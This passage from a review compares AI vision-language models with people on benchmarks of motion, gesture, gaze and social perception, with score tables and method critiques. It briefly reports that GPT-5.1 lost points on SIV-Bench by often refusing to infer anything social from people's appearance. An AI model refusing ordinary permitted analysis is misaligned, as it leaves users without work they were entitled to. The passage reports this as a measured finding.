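A grid of triangles still shows where everything is. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) removes that information too. Every frame of its 451 SpookyBench videos looks like random black and white speckle, and the hidden word, object or scene appears only when the video plays.

For words and objects, the software starts with the outline of the content and two fields of random noise. At time $t$, the pixel at column $x$ and row $y$ has the value

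$$F_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} N_1(x,\; y + vt) & \text{inside the outline} \\ N_2(x,\; y - vt) & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the noise fields and $v$ is the speed. The speckle inside the outline drifts one way and the speckle outside drifts the other. People group the dots that move together, so the word stands out, and it vanishes when they pause the video.

Six people identified 98% of the content in the videos, while all 29 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. The videos have no social content, but the test isolates the ability to see a form by combining movements over time, which point-light displays also require.

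Upadhyay and colleagues also reduced the frame rate, for three people and for four models: GPT-4o and three versions of Qwen. This makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap between people and models comes from the format. If people score $H_{30}$ at 30 frames per second and $H_f$ at a lower rate $f$, and a model scores $M$ at that lower rate, then the lower rate accounts for

$$\frac{H_{30} - H_f}{H_{30} - M}$$

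of the gap. The rest is what remains when people and the model see the same frames.

| Frames per second | People | Models | Share of the gap due to the lower frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% | 38% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

People also fail the test at one frame per second, Google's default for Gemini, so it can't be used to judge the models at that rate. At 30 frames per second, the frame rate doesn't explain the models' failure. Upadhyay and colleagues also tried 60 frames per second, according to their conference slides, and the models still scored 0%.

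Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two open models on 400 of the videos, but both still scored 0% on the rest. They conclude that the models' design prevents them from extracting the motion. That is plausible, but 400 videos is a small training set, and the preparation of the images may be partly at fault. The speckles are only one to three pixels wide, so any software that shrinks the frames before the model receives them would blur the speckles and erase the movement.

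In another experiment, the researchers calculated the optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image has moved since the previous frame, and drew the boundaries between differently moving areas onto the speckle. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52%. The models could recognise the content once another program had turned the motion into a visible shape. Shrinking may still have caused the earlier failures, since an outline survives it much better than a speckle does. The method also failed on scenes with complex movement, where GPT-4o got only 3.5% right. The outlines of moving bodies broke into fragments, so the method would be of limited use for recognising a movement such as a nurse stepping back.

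### A network that takes in only motion

Optical flow had helped an earlier network recognise people from dots. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, trained their Motion Perceiver on ordinary videos of ten actions, such as sitting down, throwing and kicking. They then tested it on point-light displays, which were not in its training data.

Motion Perceiver divides each frame into patches, and an image encoder describes every patch with a list of numbers. The network picks a patch $i$ in one frame and estimates its position in frame $m$:

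$$\hat{g}_i(m) = \sum_j q_{ij}(m)\, g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the position of patch $j$ in frame $m$, and the weight $q_{ij}(m)$ is larger when patch $j$ looks more like patch $i$. The flow is the change in this estimate from one frame to the next. If the best match for a patch showing the wrist is in column 10 in one frame and column 12 in the next, the wrist has moved two columns to the right.

One part of the network compares these flows with six typical patterns it learned in training. Another adds up the movement to the left, right, up and down, regardless of the order of the frames. The network combines both results to choose an action.

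Motion Perceiver recognised 69% of actions from only six dots on the body, compared with 86% for people and 10% for guessing. Three other networks recognised at least 90% of the actions in ordinary video but only 10% to 16% from the dots. Two of those three used optical flow alongside the ordinary images, so supplying the flow is not enough if the network can rely on appearance during training. Motion Perceiver scored only 20% on a harder set with 60 actions, though the other networks scored below 7%. It only chooses an action from a list, so its success does not extend to intentions.

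Reversing the frames lowered the model's score on the six dots from 69% to 39%, and shuffling the frames lowered it to 33%. People's scores also fell. A drop would be expected in a system that relies on the order of events, because someone sitting down looks like someone standing up when the film runs backwards.

Han and colleagues also tested people with almost as little information as the models had. Given three frames spread over the whole clip, people recognised more than 40% of the actions from six dots. Their scores fell by up to half but stayed far above the 10% chance level. ActPLD's models had eight frames, but from a much shorter stretch of the action, and more dots on each body. The result suggests that people would also do worse on ActPLD's frames, perhaps by a lot.

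### Predicting where an actor will go

Some tests need very little motion, and recent models do much better on them. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, adapted Amanda Woodward's experiment with babies and a reaching hand. In their version, a cartoon figure such as a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects. The screen turns grey, and the objects reappear with their positions swapped. The viewer then chooses between two pictures of what happens next. The expected answer is that the figure will go to the same object as before.

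In the other half of the films, a pendulum pushes something lifeless, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The ball should go to the same place as before, whatever is there now. Each type has 100 films, and 200 adults watched one film each. Guessing would give 50%. The test has a version with models up to early 2026:

| | Living actor | Lifeless actor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 81% | 78% |
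| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 65.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 51.5% |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | 44% |

A model must score well on both living and lifeless actors, because always giving the same kind of answer would score well on one of them. For example, always choosing the same place would score 0% for living actors and 100% for lifeless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards choosing the same place, and GPT-5.2 leaned towards choosing the same object. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from people on either type of actor.

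The models identified whether an actor was alive with an average accuracy of 98%, but six of the eight did poorly at predicting what a living actor would do. Treger and Ullman conclude that these models recognise a living thing without inferring that it has goals. They also showed that small networks learn the task faster when the training data labels each actor as animate or not. With 320 examples, a network that had the labels reached 100%, while one without them reached about 80%. This is unsurprising, because the label shows which of the two rules applies.

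The test gave models two frames per second and at most ten frames, which was enough because the cartoon shows who the actor is and a still of the girl next to the cake shows where she went. Good scores are therefore evidence that a model can infer a simple goal, but not that it can interpret kinematics. A model's training text may also have included descriptions of Woodward's well-known experiment. A quarter of the adults disagreed with the expected answer for living actors, so a score above theirs means only that a model follows the researchers' rule more consistently.

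### What better video would change

Some newer models do use motion and order. Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Don't Glance*, tested eleven open models in November 2026 with computer-generated films of things like colliding objects, turning gears and balls chasing each other. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for always giving the most common answer. To take account of that baseline, the researchers convert a score $a$ and a baseline $b$ into

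$$a_{\text{adj}} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

which gives 0 for a model that does no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. When the models saw only the last frame, three of the five that took this version lost 14 to 15 percentage points on this measure. Shuffling the frames cost the two strongest models in that comparison about 10 points. Hanif and colleagues therefore found an effect of order that was missing from the triangles. Their scenes are mostly physical, though, and a gear that turns the wrong way is much easier to define than a triangle that coaxes.

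The models in the triangle test were given all sixteen frames, numbered in order, but their descriptions barely changed when the order was reversed. That part of the failure comes from the models. The rest of the gap between their scores and people's is harder to explain, because the people watched the film instead of the grid of frames. In ActPLD, the format probably explains much of the gap, since a fraction of a second leaves out most of an action and nearly all of the response to it. SpookyBench is the clearest case of models failing even at frame rates high enough for people, but the newest models tested on it date from 2025.

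None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Repeating ActPLD with longer clips would be cheap. A five-second clip at 30 frames per second has 150 frames, well within the 600 images Anthropic allows per request. It would use only 3,750 tokens at ActPLD's resolution, which takes 25 tokens per frame, and about 45,000 at 640 by 360 pixels. If people judged the same eight frames and five-second clips, the experimenters could calculate how much of the gap between people and models is due to format for bodies in motion, as the frame-rate test lets them do for speckle.

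## Testing AI models on video of people

Ordinary video of people includes faces, clothes, furniture and often conversation, which animations of dots and triangles leave out. The extra information should make social meaning easier to read, but it also lets a model answer correctly without using the movement. For example, if a model is asked how two people in a classroom know each other, "teacher and pupil" is a good guess from the setting alone.

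Researchers call such a route to the right answer a shortcut, and they can look for one by removing part of the model's input. If the model does as well without the video, the wording of the question was enough to answer it. If it does as well with only a transcript, the speech was enough. If it does as well with one frame, it needed the setting or a posture but no movement. Four tests from 2025 and 2026 make these checks to very different degrees.

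### Mime without words or props

Mimes don't speak and they handle objects that aren't there, so a model can't rely on speech or visible objects to interpret their performances. For *MimeQA*, Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) collected 101 mime videos from YouTube, averaging about four and a half minutes, and wrote 806 questions about them. Some questions are about what a mime is pretending to hold or do. Others are about why someone acted as they did in one scene, or how a relationship changed over the whole story.

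Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference answer. GPT-4o agreed with a human marker on 92% of a sample of 352 answers. Because the questions aren't multiple choice, the test has no ordinary chance level. The best substitute is each model's score when it gets the question without the video.

| | Question and video | Question only | Pretend objects and activities, with video |
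|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 15.5% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.6% | 13.3% | 20.4% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 22.2% | 19.5% | 7.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 21.6% | 20.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.1% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-Video | 19.4% | 17.2% | 9.5% |
| People | 86.0% | not tested | 89.8% |

Adding the video raised the scores of the three commercial models by 13 to 23 points, but raised InternVL2.5's score by only one point. On questions about social judgement, InternVL2.5 did better without the video (43.7%) than with it (33.3%). The wording of a question can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In one video, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave a phone inside the patient. When asked how the surgeons' actions fitted their professionalism, Gemini 1.5 Pro replied that they had behaved professionally.

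Most models did better with written words. GPT-4o scored 37.9% on videos with signs or banners and 24.5% on the rest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.8% and 31.8%. These gaps may instead arise because the videos with signs have clearer stories. A better-controlled comparison used the same videos with and without their titles, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 24.3% with them and 20.1% without.

Li and colleagues sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes on 20 videos and found that 40% came from misreading an imagined object. In one scene, a man lifts two imaginary children onto his shoulders, and the model interpreted this as grabbing a trapeze. When the question mentioned the children, the model followed the scene and correctly answered that he juggled them.

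MimeQA is strong evidence that models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro understood little of what people convey without words. It is weaker evidence about movement itself, because a still pose can show that a mime is playing the violin. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating movement. They recorded 86 mimed actions with motion capture, put them on animated characters, and varied the character, background and viewpoint. People identified the actions almost perfectly throughout, but the accuracy of the models' free-form answers approached zero under the most misleading changes. A model that relied on the movement should have lost far less accuracy, because the movement was still visible.

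### Detecting a gesture, knowing it and explaining it

A model that misreads a gesture may not have seen it, may not know what it can mean, or may choose the wrong meaning for the situation. In *Mind the Motions*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) test for each of these failures separately. Their data set, Motion2Mind, has 1,022 items from films, sitcoms and reality shows. Each four-second clip supplies up to 32 frames, or eight per second, so a quick gesture has a fair chance of appearing in several.

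Each question in the knowledge test gives a gesture, such as crossing the arms, and offers four possible meanings, or gives a meaning and offers four possible gestures. The test has no video. Large language models did at least as well as psychologists on it.

To test detection, the researchers asked whether a named gesture appeared in a clip. Psychology experts were right 89% of the time and other people 92%, but OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were right only 45% of the time. The small model InternVL3-2B scored 95.6%, probably because it nearly always answered yes. Answering that way can score so well only if the gesture was present in nearly every question, so o1 missed more than half of the gestures, including an obvious smile. Its score doesn't show how often it would report a gesture that wasn't there. When the models had to pick the right gesture from several, where guessing would score 25%,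 o1 scored 64% and InternVL3-2B 67%. Most of the difference between them on the yes-or-no question therefore came from how readily each model said yes.

In the explanation test, the model has to describe what a gesture means in its scene. Some gestures are plainly visible but don't indicate any particular state of mind, and the correct answer for these is that they mean nothing.

| | Meaningful gestures | Meaningless gestures |
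|---|---|---|
| Psychology experts | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| Other people | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 65.5% | 30.0% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 66.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the models did as well on meaningful gestures as people without training in psychology. Their mistakes came from reading meaning into movements that had none. For example, o1 interpreted a person sitting forward as showing empathy.

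The overall scores hide this pattern. Lee and colleagues report 69.3% for the non-experts and 62.5% for o1, but the two did not answer the same mix of questions. From o1's three scores, the share of meaningless gestures among its questions must have been about

$$\frac{64.9 - 62.5}{64.9 - 50.6} \approx 0.17$$

or one in six. The same calculation gives half or more for the 50 items that people judged. With o1's mix, the non-experts would have averaged about 65%, which is only 2.5 points ahead.

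In everyday conversation, a model that always reports a social signal would be wrong far more often than one time in six. For *Social Signal Bench*, Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026) asked trained raters to look for signals such as hesitation, interest and scepticism in online videos, sales calls and long two-person conversations. The raters found none in 47% of the test clips. On video, open seven-billion-parameter models trained on the raters' labels beat general-purpose frontier models in the November 2026 test. They may have learned to recognise the signals better, or only how often raters report one.

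It is also unclear how much the explanation score on Motion2Mind depends on the video. The question names the gesture, and the model gets up to a minute of dialogue. When Lee and colleagues reduced the number of frames from 32 to 4, explanation scores fell less than detection scores, which they attribute to the dialogue script. Models can also rely on language in a related task, choosing the next line of dialogue, on which o1 scored 95.7% and the experts scored 90.0%.

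### A popular dictionary as the answer key

The possible meanings come from Joe Navarro's *The Dictionary of Body Language*, a popular guide from 2018. It lists 407 gestures and other signs, with about five meanings for each. A human annotator picked the meaning that best fitted the scene or marked the gesture as meaningless, and a second annotator checked the choice.

In one of the test's answers, crossed arms show that someone feels insecure or threatened, but people may also cross their arms because they are cold. The annotators could use the scene to rule out the least plausible readings, but they could not choose an explanation that was missing from the dictionary. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with Navarro's dictionary as the annotators applied it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary is only a stand-in for established knowledge, that psychologists still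 debate many of its definitions, and that it draws mainly on Western sources.

If language models match gestures to the dictionary better than psychologists do on the knowledge test, they may know more about body language, or they may have been trained on the dictionary or one of its many summaries. The psychologists' lower scores might even be a sign of expertise, since psychologists are used to judging gestures in context.

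The choice of clips adds two more difficulties. Most of the people in them are acting, so the right answer describes what a character is meant to feel, much as the script of a Frith-Happé film describes what the animator intended. Also, a Qwen model wrote the first descriptions of the clips, and the researchers then dropped gestures that had no match in the dictionary. Subtle movements that the model missed had little chance of getting into the test.

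### Visible scenes, hidden states and predictions

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more natural behavior, using 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube that last about half a minute on average. Its 5,455 questions fall into three groups: the visible scene, such as what people are doing or wearing; hidden states, such as emotions, intentions and relationships; and what will happen next or would have happened in other circumstances. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

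In the revised version of July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro is still the best of twelve models on the full test. The researchers tested every model on the original videos, on versions with subtitles added for the dialogue, and on versions with all on-screen text removed.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original video | Subtitles added | On-screen text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible scene | 85.1% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
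| Hidden states | 54.3% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Prediction | 60.5% | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| All questions | 61.7% | 62.4% | 60.2% |

The subtitles made little difference. Even for hidden states, removing the text lowered the twelve models' scores by only about two points on average. But a model that accepts sound can still process the speech without the text. In a separate comparison, Kong and colleagues removed the sound from the original videos for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its score for hidden states fell by 2.4%. The model therefore probably did not rely mainly on speech.

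Giving a model more kinds of input can even make it perform worse. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tested whether models can detect lies in group conversations. The baseline model did best with the transcript alone. Adding faces, bodies and voices lowered its score, averaged over the types of answer, from 44.5 to 31.4.

A silent video without text still shows rooms, clothes and ages, and models' wrong answers on SIV-Bench suggest that they rely on these cues. The models assume that people in a classroom are teacher and student. They mistake two friends wearing different teams' shirts for teammates, although the shirts suggest opponents. They also tend to mistake a boss and an employee for colleagues, perhaps because both are in an office and the difference lies in how they treat each other.

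*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) uses videos of young children to separate setting from behaviour more clearly. Among the open models, openPangu-VL came closest to people overall.

| | People | openPangu-VL, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Where the scene takes place | 90.6% | 85.8% |
| Main activity | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| What happens at a given moment | 95.3% | 53.8% |
| What people attend to together | 93.2% | 48.8% |

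The model nearly matches people on questions that a single frame could answer. It falls more than 40 points behind them on the last two questions, which require finding the right moment or following two people's attention. The model is small, so the gap may be a different size for the leading commercial models.

SIV-Bench's scores also depend on how Kong and colleagues chose the questions. They gave the candidate questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4o mini and threw out those that all three answered correctly. They then had people write 2,359 more questions that were meant to be difficult. Models would probably score higher than 54% on hidden states if they were tested on a random sample of questions about the same videos.

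The newest results come from an even harder selection, the 200 questions with the most wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 45.5% of them right and GPT-5.1 got 39.0%, while three people averaged 74.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% on these questions and 61.7% on the full set, so the selection alone accounts for much of the gap with the human score. GPT-5.1 also lost points because it often refused to infer anything social from people's appearance, which the human participants did readily.

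### Friends or strangers in twenty seconds

The answer keys of MimeQA, Motion2Mind and SIV-Bench depend largely on how somebody interpreted the videos. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asks whether two people have met before, which is a question with a factual answer.

The researchers took 96 pairs from a large collection of recorded conversations. Half of the pairs already knew each other, as friends, relatives, partners or colleagues, and half were strangers. All of them were playing the same ice-breaker, discussing a choice such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal whether they knew each other. The researchers also balanced the pairs by recording site and by whether the two people were the same gender, and nobody appears in more than one pair. Each clip lasts about 20 seconds.

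Separate groups of 92 to 94 Americans read the transcripts, listened to the sound, or watched the video with sound. Each person judged about 32 pairs. The researchers ran the models in July 2026 with nearly the same instructions.

The count of 26 models from seven companies lists the same model again when it was given a different type of input or more room to reason. Nine of the 26 were given transcripts, twelve were given audio, and only five were given video. Those five are Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, each at two reasoning settings, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested only on transcripts.

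| Input | Observer | All pairs correct | Familiar pairs correct | Stranger pairs correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Average person | 49.9% | 54.6% | 45.3% | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Transcript | Majority vote | 51.0% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| Transcript | GPT-4o mini | 56.2% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Sound | Average person | 56.3% | 57.2% | 55.5% | 0.32 | −0.02 |
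| Sound | Majority vote | 63.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Sound and picture | Average person | 60.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Sound and picture | Majority vote | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| Sound and picture | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |

The table shows the best model for each input. With only the transcript, neither people nor models did reliably better than guessing. The best model that watched the video scored higher than the average person but five points lower than the majority vote. With only 96 pairs, that five-point difference could easily be chance, and the plausible range for the model's score is 57% to 75%.

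The majority vote is more accurate than individual voters because some of their mistakes cancel out. If 31 people were each right 61% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 89% of the time. The actual majority was right only 72% of the time because people tend to misjudge the same pairs. Many of those pairs were hard for models too.

### Sensitivity and response bias

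Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised nearly all the strangers but fewer than half of the familiar pairs. Girard and colleagues interpret this using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well an observer can tell two things apart and how readily the observer gives one answer.

Suppose that each clip gives an observer an impression of familiarity. Familiar pairs give a stronger impression than strangers on average, but the two groups overlap. The observer says "familiar" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. Response bias, or c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the observer needs more evidence to say "familiar" than to say "stranger".

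Two proportions are enough to calculate both. $H$ is the share of familiar pairs that the observer calls familiar, and $F$ is the share of stranger pairs that the observer calls familiar:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Gemini 3.5 Flash called 20 of the 48 familiar pairs familiar, and 4 of the 48 stranger pairs. After a small correction that guards against proportions of exactly 0 or 1, $H$ is 0.418 and $F$ is 0.092. Their positions on the curve are −0.21 and −1.33, so

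$$d' = -0.21 + 1.33 = 1.12, \qquad c = \frac{0.21 + 1.33}{2} = 0.77$$

For the majority vote, d′ is 1.16 and c is 0.06. The model and the majority vote distinguished the pairs about equally well, but the model's threshold was much higher.

Favouring "stranger" lowers the strongest models' accuracy, although Girard and colleagues write that the models reach their accuracy this way. When half of the pairs are strangers, a bias in either direction reduces accuracy. An unbiased observer with a sensitivity of 1.12 would be right about 71% of the time, which is almost the crowd's score, while the model scored 66.7%. The researchers make the same point when they note that moving the threshold would raise the score without improving discrimination.

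Bias also affects how reliable each of a model's answers is. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right in 20 of the 24 cases where it answered "familiar", but in only 44 of the 72 where it answered "stranger".

### Why the models say "stranger"

The models differ in how they lean when judging whether two people know each other. Given the sound, Mistral's Voxtral called every pair familiar, while Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio answered "strangers" for every pair it gave an answer on. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaned towards "familiar" when given only audio (c = −0.48) and towards "stranger" when also given video. These differences count against the explanation that the models have learned that people in recordings are usually strangers, since that should make them all lean the same way to a similar degree. Girard and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

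Still, all five entries that watched the video leaned towards "stranger", and so did eight of the nine that read transcripts, where the evidence is weakest. A model may answer "stranger" unless there is a positive sign of shared history, such as a nickname or a private joke. The game could also push it towards that answer, since strangers usually play ice-breakers. Both explanations are guesses, but researchers could easily test them by telling the models that half of the pairs know each other, or by rewording the question. Girard and colleagues used only one wording for the models.

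### What the picture added

People who saw and heard the pairs were right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who only heard them (plausible range 1.9 to 6.8 points). The best model's accuracy was 66.7% with or without the video. Girard and colleagues conclude that people use visible behaviour that the strongest models miss.

The comparison is less clear for individual models. Sensitivity shows it better than accuracy, because bias changes between the two conditions.

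| | Sensitivity with sound | Sensitivity with sound and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, minimal reasoning | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, high reasoning | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Three of the five entries improved with the picture and two got worse, and their average rose only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67. The human result is much more reliable, because people made about 3,000 judgements for each type of input, while each model made 96. A gain of 4.5 points would be about four more correct pairs, far too few to detect in a single model. So the test shows that the picture helped people, but it can't rule out that it helped some models as much.

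It doesn't show that people gained from movement either. A still frame could show that two people look like mother and daughter, or that they sit close together. A version with one frame and the full sound would separate such cues from nods, shared laughter and the way people turn towards each other. The models may also have received little movement, since Google's default rate would give Gemini only about 20 frames per clip.

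### Following someone's gaze in a photograph

The number of frames can't explain a failure on a photograph. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the researchers took 1,360 photos of a man at a table with two to four objects and asked which object he was looking at. People had answered the same question about 900 similar photos in a pilot study, and GPT-4o answered it for both sets.

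| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pilot photos | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, pilot photos | 58% | 43% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2, main photos | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In *Can Vision Language Models Follow Human Gaze?* (2025), a first report on the pilot photos, only 20 of 111 models did better than guessing.

The researchers tested which cues the models were using by having the man keep his head still and move only his eyes. In some photos his head pointed at the object he was looking at, and in others it pointed at a different one. When his head and eyes pointed in different directions and there were at least three objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at. Changing the direction of his eyes had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2's answers.

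Zhang, Feng and colleagues checked several other explanations. Sharper images didn't help GPT-5.2, which scored 39% at both 448 by 448 and 1024 by 1024 pixels. People did well with the smaller size. Listing the objects from left to right raised the model's score by only two points, so it was not simply confusing their names. Even when the head and eyes pointed the same way, the models were less precise than people, so they don't read head direction very well either.

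The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the training data, because head and eyes usually point the same way in internet photos. They retrained GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model with the same bias, on some of their own photos. On new photos in which head and eyes disagreed, its accuracy rose from 16% to 34%. That supports their explanation, but the model still got most of these photos wrong, and the experiment did not include a general video-language model. The main study used only one man. The models also had to answer with a letter and no reasoning, so a newer model that examines the eyes step by step might do better.

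Judging where people are looking from the direction of their head often works well enough, because people tend to turn towards what interests them, but it fails when someone moves only their eyes. If the nurse keeps her head turned towards her colleague and watches the robot from the corner of her eye, a model with this bias would classify her as not having noticed the robot, which might then wait for a sign she has already given.

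## Comparing models with human ratings and brain responses

Researchers can check which object a man is looking at, but there is no independent answer to how tense a conversation is, so they compare a model's judgement with the average of many people's ratings. Some also compare models with the brain activity of people watching the same films. Two such studies seem to contradict each other. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* found that vision models predict social ratings poorly (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025). *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* found that GPT-4V's ratings agreed closely with people's (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

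### From internal features to a predicted rating

Garcia and colleagues tested 348 image models, 8 video models and more than 20 language models on 250 three-second clips of people in everyday activities. They did not ask the models questions, which most of the models could not have answered. At least ten people had rated each clip on eight scales, including how much the people in it face each other, communicate or act together.

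When a network processes a clip, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal features. The researchers compressed each list to about 4,700 numbers, $x_i$ for clip $i$, and looked for weights $w$ that turn this list into the clip's average rating, $y_i$. Their method, ridge regression, finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{200} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

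The first term is the error on the 200 clips used for fitting. Because there are far more weights than clips, the fit could easily reproduce those ratings by coincidence. The second term therefore penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. The researchers then used the weights to predict ratings for the other 50 clips. A model's score is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for guessing.

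The same method works for brain scans. Four people watched the clips in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Here $y_i$ is the response of one small patch of brain to clip $i$.

A low score can mean that the features lack the information, or that a weighted sum fitted to 200 clips can't extract it. The image models also had no information about the order of events, because the researchers averaged each model's features over seven frames. Using a single frame gave almost identical results.

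### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because an average rating depends partly on who happened to give the ratings. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could be expected to reach despite this variation. To estimate it, researchers can split the raters into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full average is

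$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

and a model that matched the underlying average exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the measured one. If the halves correlate at 0.60, for example, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87.

Garcia and colleagues instead used the agreement between raters as the ceiling for ratings, and the agreement between two halves of the scans as the ceiling for brain responses. These ceilings are usually lower than $\sqrt{\rho}$, so models appear closer to the limit than they are.

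### Captions did better than pixels

The language models received captions instead of clips. The researchers had 150 people describe the clips in one sentence each and collected at least five captions per clip. The table compares the language model and the image model with the highest average scores.

| Rating | Language model (MiniLM), from captions | Image model (CLIP), from frames |
|---|---|---|
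| Size of the space | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Intensity | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Of the 30 models with the highest averages, 28 were language models, two were image models and none were video models. CLIP could detect that people were facing each other but was much worse at detecting whether they were doing something together.

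The language models worked from captions written by people who had watched the clips and already decided whether the people in them were, for example, talking or fighting, so the models' lead is not evidence that they can read movement. The caption instructions asked for "actions and interactions", which Garcia and colleagues acknowledge may have steered the captions towards social content. Shuffling the words lowered the scores on only two of the eight ratings, while removing nouns or verbs lowered most of them, so the models evidently got much of their information from single words such as "talking".

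Qin and colleagues also used these clips to test their network that receives only gaze links. It predicted "facing" and "communicating" better than DeiT3-L, which they treat as the best vision model. But in Garcia and colleagues' results, CLIP scored higher than DeiT3-L on both "facing" (0.78 to 0.63) and "communicating" (0.49 to 0.37), so the gaze network may not have beaten every vision model.

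### The lateral visual pathway

Neuroscientists have long distinguished a ventral visual pathway, which recognises objects and places, from a dorsal one, which locates them. More recently, some have proposed a third, lateral pathway that specialises in moving, social scenes. This pathway runs from an area that responds to motion, through areas that respond to bodies and objects, to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. Parts of this groove respond when a viewer sees people interacting. It also contains the region that, as Saxe and colleagues found, responds to how a movement relates to its surroundings.

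The next table gives the scores of the video model and the image model that predicted brain responses best overall.

| Brain region | Pathway | Video model (X3D-S) | Image model (BEiT v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion area | Lateral | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Body area | Lateral | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Object area | Lateral | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Superior temporal sulcus, rear | Lateral | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Superior temporal sulcus, front | Lateral | 0.25 | 0.29 |
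| Face area | Ventral | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Place area | Ventral | 0.52 | 0.59 |

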